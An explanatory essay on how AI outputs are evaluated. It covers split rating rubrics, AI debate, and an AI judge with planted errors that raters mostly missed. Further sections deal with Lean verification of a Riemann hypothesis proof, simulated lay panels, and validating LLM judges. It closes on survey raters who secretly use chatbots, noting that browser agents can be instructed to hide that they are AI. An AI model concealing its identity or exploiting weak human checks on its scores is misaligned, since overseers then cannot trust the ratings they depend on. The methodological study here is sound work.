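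Flattery and poor help don't always occur together. In one set of responses that Ariel and Laban tested, 35.0% flattered the user but only 7.5% left out the substance. A reply can praise a business plan and still explain why the bank will refuse the loan. A single rating of "helpfulness" combines the two, so a developer who cares about both should ask raters about them separately.

### Splitting a judgment into parts

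Ariel and Laban had raters score each reply from 0 to 3 on whether it advanced the user's goal, whether it dealt with the practical obstacle, and how far comforting talk had replaced useful content. For the last question, raters mentally deleted every purely supportive sentence and judged what was left. If almost nothing remained, the reply got the worst score.

Two outside raters recruited through Prolific applied these rules to 191 replies. Their agreement with the authors (weighted kappa) was 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82 on the three questions. The median agreement between crowd workers and experts in the earlier study of empathy was much lower, at 0.33, though the tasks differ and two raters are very few. The results show that people outside the research team can apply the rules, but not that the rules capture good advice, since the authors wrote them.

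The authors had also identified the obstacle in every scenario beforehand, which is often the hard part. A lay rater who has been told about a benefits deadline can check whether a reply mentions it, but may otherwise never think of it.

Splitting the work also doesn't guarantee a more accurate score. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI judge of teaching videos made of three programs. One lists the content and possible mistakes, another scores accuracy and coverage, and a third plays the intended student. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three together missed the reference scores by 0.55 points on average, the same as a single program doing everything. The advantage of splitting was that the first program's list had timestamps, so a person could go to the right moment in the video and check.

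### Arguments from both sides

Another way to help raters is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers. Each can win by exposing the other's mistakes, and a rater may find it easier to assess an objection than to find the problem alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 and tested it with a program as the judge, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two opponents took turns choosing them.

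Early results with people were less encouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading arguments for competing answers didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. Debate helped in later experiments. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments.

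In both later experiments, debaters could quote the hidden story and software confirmed that the quotes were genuine, so the judges had some evidence they could rely on. People judging an ordinary dispute over medical advice have no such guarantee, because one side can accurately cite a bad study.

Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Judgments were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. The benefit was smaller for people who began with sceptical views, which makes debate less useful when raters' existing beliefs are the problem.

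### More time and more sources

Giving raters more time helps if they know how to use it, but on questions that are hard to answer with a web search, hiring experts in the relevant field helps more. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions of this kind in biology, physics and chemistry. Highly skilled people from other fields spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question, with full web access, and were right 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the relevant field were right 65% of the time.

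For ordinary factual claims, search results are more useful than explanations written by a language model. Chenglei Si and colleagues compared the two in a 2023 experiment with 80 online workers. The explanations saved time and led to similar accuracy overall, but people relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. Showing a case for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but neither that nor combining search results with explanations produced better judgments than search results alone.

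### Experts with an assistant that makes planted errors

An AI judge that assists raters can catch mistakes they miss, but it can also introduce its own. Dong and colleagues measured both effects. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan and had them score 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers warned them that the AI judge could be wrong, but didn't say they had altered some of its scores by at least two points.

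After raters saw AI scores that the researchers had not altered, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points and they agreed with one another more. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI judge had flagged the mistake, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

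The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, and the gain shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the team used only the raters' original scores as the reference. Also, no comparison group rescored the videos without AI help, so practice may explain some of the gain.

The raters clearly disagreed with only 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct AI scores. Together, these rates give a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.1. The raters caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors, and they noticed undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism.

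Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 scores and 100 are wrong. A rater who objects to 44% of wrong scores and 10% of correct ones would object to 44 wrong scores and 90 correct ones. An objection would therefore be a reason to recheck the score, not proof of an error.

Raters also rarely acted differently when they noticed a bad score. They revised 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was wrong and 17% where it was right. Revising so few scores limited the harm from planted errors, but it also kept raters from benefiting much when the assistant was right. A developer who uses such a system should record raters' objections as well as their final scores, because the objections contain more information.

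Professional training doesn't prevent people from following bad AI advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 study, researchers gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. Lay raters know less about the subject, so such errors would presumably mislead them even more easily.

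### How Lean checked the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, correctness can be established without relying on a rater's impression. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No panel of experts could have read it all, but a day later the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

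Their statement, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists what they had established:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid according to several independent checking programs.

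Computers handled the last three points. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib. Rubinstein (2026) checked all 175,187 files himself and reports the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first point depended on people who understood both number theory and Lean.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, shows how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that leaves out "positive" is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because Lean only checks that the statement is meaningful.

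Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote a theorem about positive numbers that are also equal to zero, Lean would accept a proof of it immediately, because no such numbers exist to serve as counterexamples.

A valid proof can also establish less than its readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

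Human mathematicians had already written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. Other theorems rest on much longer definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the difficult ones.

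Checking a proof also doesn't explain it, so mathematicians could be sure the theorem was true while they were still working out why. On November 22, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft that tried to present the argument in ordinary mathematical language, but it relied on 13 assumptions that were proved in the Lean code and not in the draft. Anthropic researchers later cut the formal proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed every check.

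### Why fairness has no proof checker

Formal checking is the most successful case of splitting a judgment into parts. Software checks millions of steps, and people check a statement short enough to understand. It works because mathematicians agree on what the terms in that statement mean.

Most normative standards have no such agreed definition. A program could perfectly enforce a company's ban on 500 insulting words in its office chatbot. But a message can degrade a colleague without using any of those words, and a harmless message can quote one. To check whether the list captures what a reasonable colleague would find degrading, the company would have to judge which messages are degrading, which is what it hoped the program would do.

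Adding more rules doesn't remove this difficulty. When a formal definition of fairness gives an answer that people find clearly unfair, they usually conclude that the definition is wrong. Mathematicians can also reject a bad definition, but once they agree on one, they accept its consequences, even surprising ones. Raters who agree on a definition of fairness may abandon it at the next difficult case.

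A proof contains everything needed to check it, but judging a chatbot's reply may require facts outside the text. Whether "you can skip a dose" is dangerous depends on the medicine and the patient, so no program can determine that from the sentence alone.

Software can still check parts of many answers. If a chatbot tells a customer that she isn't entitled to a refund, a program can confirm the purchase date, the arithmetic and the wording of the policy the chatbot quotes. People then have to decide whether it is fair to refuse her if she was in hospital when the deadline passed.

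## Replacing the panel with a language model

A developer who changes a chatbot every week may need hundreds of thousands of judgments, more than most can afford to buy from people. Many use a language model instead, in one of two ways. An *automated judge* scores the outputs itself, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Petrova and Burden's tests. A *simulated panel* is a model that researchers prompt many times to answer as different members of the public, to predict what real people would say. A judge that rejects a medical answer most people accept may be right, but a simulated panel that does so has failed, because it is meant only to predict people's answers.

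### Simulated reasonable people

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested whether simulated panels reproduce lay judgments about the law by repeating three published experiments with up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered both with and without personas, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democratic. Each judgment came from a fresh session, so a model couldn't remember the other version of a story and adjust its answers to look consistent. In the first two experiments, Arbel mainly checked whether changing the story moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

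The first was Jaeger's experiment on negligence, in which people cared whether others usually took a precaution but not whether it was worth its cost. Legal textbooks emphasise cost, so a model that had learned only from textbooks should have shown the opposite pattern. All but one of the models gave more weight to custom than to cost, as people had.

In the second experiment, by Roseanna Sommers, a shopper buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. The clerk lies either about what the item is or about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the shopper, yet also thought the shopper had consented more in that case. Seven of the eight models reproduced each of these two results.

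The table shows how far each change in the story moved the average answer:

| Change in the story | People | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution is common, not rare: negligence (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Precaution is worth its cost: negligence (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| Lie is about the points, not the item: how much it mattered (1 to 7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Lie is about the points, not the item: consent (1 to 7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

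The directions match in every row, but the sizes differ widely. The models' overall ratings could also be wrong. After the lie about the points, people rated the shopper's consent at 4.72, above the middle of the scale, while the models rated it at 2.42. A court that used the models to find out whether ordinary people would see consent here would get the wrong answer.

The third experiment, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, concerned a $2.99 fee that a seller had denied charging but had put in the small print. Lay people gave high ratings to the chance that a court would enforce the fee, middling ones to the customer's consent and low ones to fairness. All eight models gave the same order, but the legally trained people in the original study did too, so the order doesn't show which group's judgment the models reproduce. Five models' scores were closer to the lay people's and three to the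 lawyers', a split that could easily be chance.

All three experiments had been published by 2021, so the models may have learned the results in training. Fresh sessions don't prevent that, and Arbel accepts that some leakage is possible. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by using unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models again reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well. But a simple baseline that ignored the conditions and copied the overall human distribution matched the spread of quantities people bought at least as well as any of the models.

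### Proposed uses in court and regulation

Arbel's main example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a dispute over a television advertisement that offered a fighter jet for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim, finding that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel argues only that she had no way to check what the teenagers Pepsi was addressing would have thought, not that she was wrong. A simulated panel might have given her reason to doubt her intuition.

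Regulators could use simulated panels to test the wording of labels. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was 25 years old. Litigants could also use simulated panels to rehearse arguments. A full mock jury can cost $50,000, so many litigants would otherwise not test their arguments at all.

Arbel wants judges to treat the results as a check on their intuition, not as a verdict, and to disclose the model, prompt and personas so that both sides can try alternatives. Without disclosure, a party could run 50 prompts and show the court only the most favourable result. English courts guard against the same risk in survey evidence.

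Other objections concern legitimacy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that fluent text hides how far language models fall short of what legal interpretation requires, both in method and in social acceptance. This objection is strongest where the public's participation is part of what justifies the verdict. Even an accurate forecast of jurors' votes lacks the authority jurors have as members of the community. The objection is weaker when a regulator only wants to know what shoppers understand by a label. Arbel similarly recommends simulated people most for standards that depend on what people actually think and least for those that set what people ought to do.

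Language models may also reproduce some people's views better than others'. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about reasonable amounts, including the 13 from Tobia's third experiment. The models came fairly close to the average human answer, but they tended to favour the government and corporations more than people did, and they matched white, male, older and more educated respondents best. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary, but if they hold up, a simulated panel would be a poor choice for deciding how long a police traffic stop may reasonably last, which was one of the questions.

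### The average without the spread

The models in that study also gave much more uniform answers than people did. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measured the same problem across a large collection of social science experiments. The model's answers typically had about half the standard deviation of people's answers, and for 28 outcomes the model gave the same answer every time.

The spread of a simulated panel's ratings matters whenever a standard depends on a minority. Suppose people rate how offensive a joke is from 0 to 10, and their ratings form a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. About 7% of people would rate it 7 or higher. In a simulated panel with the same average but half the standard deviation, only about 0.1% would. A company that used the simulated panel to block jokes that at least 5% of the public would rate 7 or higher would fail to block this one.

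Language models reproduce the spread of public opinion better when asked what percentage of people would choose each answer than when asked to play one person after another. The 2026 benchmark *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured how far each method's results were from the human distribution, where zero means identical. The distance was 0.011 to 0.023 when models estimated percentages and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) also found that direct estimates came much closer to the real spread of opinion on US political issues.

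Both studies used questions from established surveys, whose results may have been in the models' training data. A new chatbot reply has no earlier ratings for a model to have learned from. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model predicted people's missing answers well but did worse on questions that nobody had asked before.

Personas don't reliably solve the problem either. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), studies have consistently found that simulated samples flatten groups or turn them into caricatures. A company that uses personas to test whether a video fools older viewers could end up measuring how a stereotype of an older viewer would respond.

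### Comparing a judge with human raters

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by having people rate some of the same outputs and measuring how well the scores agree. Petrova and Burden had 50 raters from Prolific rate 50 conversations, which the judge had scored as 12 clear passes, 8 clear failures and 30 borderline cases. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores and differed from the average human scores by 0.54 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

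But when the researchers sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and the raters agreed on only 70% of the conversations. The correlation can be high despite this because a constant difference between the scores doesn't affect it. If a judge scored every conversation one point above the human average, the correlation would be 1, but every conversation with a human average of 3 would move from borderline to pass.

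The 70% may understate agreement on an ordinary mix of conversations, since the researchers deliberately included many borderline ones, where people also disagreed most with one another. Still, the benchmark reports the share of scenarios that each model passes, so errors near the threshold affect its results. Random errors would largely cancel out over 904 scenarios, but errors that favour one model's style would not. Only 0.55 points separated the 6th-ranked model from the 18th. The judge was a Claude model and Claude models took the top two places, although Petrova and Burden checked for favouritism and found it negligible.

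### The alternative annotator test

A correlation of 0.84 sounds high, but it doesn't tell a developer whether the judge can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
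3. The researcher calculates *ρ*ₘ, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and *ρ*ₕ, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
4. The model beats that person if *ρ*ₘ is significantly greater than *ρ*ₕ − *ε*. The allowance *ε* reflects the money and effort that the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
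5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model and one rater tie on 65 of 100 items, the model does better on 15, and the rater does better on 20. Then *ρ*ₘ is 0.80 and *ρ*ₕ is 0.85. The model beats this rater with an allowance of 0.2, even though the rater did better on more items, but not with an allowance of 0.1, because the result is then not statistically significant.

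Passing is therefore evidence that, for at least half of the raters, the model matches the rest of the panel about as well as that rater does, or falls short by less than the allowance. It doesn't prove that the model is as good as a human rater. When Calderon and colleagues tried different allowances on ten datasets, almost all models failed below 0.05 and almost all passed above 0.3. A developer should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

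The test also has to cover each question separately. The models, all from 2024, passed the test for questions about the colour of skin lesions but did poorly on questions about their shape. Newer models may do better, but passing on one question is still weak evidence that a model will pass on another.

### Inheriting the panel's mistakes

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the judge with a perfect score is the one that always predicts the raters' majority label or, if they give numerical scores, their mean. If all the raters believe a popular myth, a judge that repeats the myth will pass, while a more accurate judge will do worse than the raters on those items. The perfect judge also gives the same label whether 51% or 99% of the panel chose it, so its answers don't show how divided the panel was.

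A judge can pass by giving nearly everything the same score. In one dataset, people rated summaries for consistency with the original articles and gave the top score 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral passed this part of the test because it gave top scores about as often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight to prevent this.

Models may also share lay raters' weaknesses. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human ratings in 20 datasets. Where people had given graded scores, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The paper suggests, but did not test, that models and non-experts may both rely on surface features. If so, a model validated against lay raters could reward the same long, confident wrong answers that mislead those raters.

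A language model won't necessarily agree with lay raters either. On the chatbot conversations in DICES, GPT-4o's kappa with the crowd's safety ratings was below −0.2, which means the model and the crowd agreed less than chance would predict. GPT-4o is now old, but the result shows why a developer needs to check a model judge on the task it will perform.

Many comparisons also give people and models different tasks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* traces how researchers reused one set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored their fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition. Later studies had models score summaries one at a time or in pairs, sometimes from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one gave the model no definition of fluency. If the model and the people disagree, it may be because their tasks differed.

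### Judges calibrated to experts

If a standard calls for expertise, a developer can train or instruct a judge to match experts instead of the public. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI does this for answers about the news. Hall is the political scientist who objected to AI companies grading their own products.

The researchers interviewed senior experts about how they judged particular answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label a set of examples, and a senior expert settled disputes. The researchers then adjusted the judge until it reproduced those labels, and tested it on examples it hadn't seen. Its F1 score was 0.81 for sorting cited sources into six types and 0.86 for deciding whether an answer was neutral. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels and has a maximum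 of 1.

Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents build judges of source quality without expert guidance. The expert-calibrated judge agreed well with the experts about which sources were bad (a kappa of 0.79), while the agents' judges had kappas of only 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison favours the calibrated judge because the experts' categories defined what counted as a bad source, while the agents had no labelled examples and invented their own scales. The result shows that a capable model won't guess a particular panel's standard, but not that the standard is correct.

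The same caution applies to neutrality. Under the experts' rules, arguing for one side at the user's request is neutral, but refusing to do so is not. This is sensible, but a company that has promised answers its users find neutral would still need to ask those users. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that equally qualified experts might have produced different labels, and that giving each answer one final label hides real disagreement.

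### Raters who use chatbots

All these checks assume that the human ratings come from humans. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested this assumption in July and August 2025 with a survey about drones and privacy, recording 250 participants' keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. The share who appeared to have used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm individual cases, but the gap between the platforms is far too large for measurement error to explain.

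The low figure for Prolific fits with its workers' ChatGPT histories, which showed that they had help from ChatGPT on about 1% of submissions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because that study counted submissions and this one counted people. Earlier studies of other tasks and platforms estimated higher rates, roughly 20% to 45%, partly because they defined AI use differently.

Asking people not to use AI seems worth the small effort. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use it. But blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered data quality. Attention checks no longer help much, and software that detects AI text is unreliable on short answers.

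AI use is harder to detect in rating tasks than in written ones, where pasted text leaves a record. A participant who asks a chatbot whether a reply is offensive and then clicks "yes" may leave only a switch between tabs, which honest participants make too. AI programs that operate a browser could complete the whole form. When Xu and Malkin tried such programs from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the programs often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. A direct question about AI use may therefore catch some of them, but not those whose users have instructed them to hide it.

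When raters use AI, validating a model judge against their ratings becomes circular, because ratings from the judge's own model inflate its measured agreement with people. Suppose a judge agrees with real people on 70% of items. If a fifth of the ratings come from the same model and match the judge exactly, measured agreement rises to 76% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%). If four-fifths do, it rises to 94%.

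The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. If two of the three raters copy their answers from the model, the model ties with each of them on every item and matches them better than the one honest rater does. The test then counts the model as beating all three raters, so the model passes, and the only rater who gave their own opinions looks like the outlier.

### Pilot tests and fresh ratings

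The evidence supports using simulated panels to prepare a study. *Probable but Not Valid* cites research in which model simulations predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did, and Arbel's models usually got the direction of an effect right. A regulator with 20 possible warning labels could use a simulated panel to choose four, then test those on people. The regulator may discard a good label this way, because *Probable but Not Valid* also cites evidence that models react to changes in wording that don't affect people. But any bad label among the four would still be tested on people before it was used.

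Automated judges can do more if people rate a random sample of the same outputs. Calderon and colleagues note that several teams have developed ways to correct a judge's results with human ratings. In a simple version, a judge might flag 30% of 10,000 replies as unfair. On a random 500 of those replies, the judge flags 31% and people flag 25%. The judge's rate is about 6 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 24%.

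If the judge and the people disagree on 10% of the 500 replies, the margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the human ratings alone. The judge makes the estimate more precise even though some of its ratings may be wrong. The correction works only if the human ratings are valid, and it applies only to the kind of replies in the sample.

A developer needs fresh human ratings when the result depends on how many people object, or on the views of a group that models tend to caricature. Fresh ratings are also needed for a new kind of output, or when opinion may have changed since the model was trained. Voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please from month to month, and a simulated panel built on older data could keep approving answers that voters had begun to reject.
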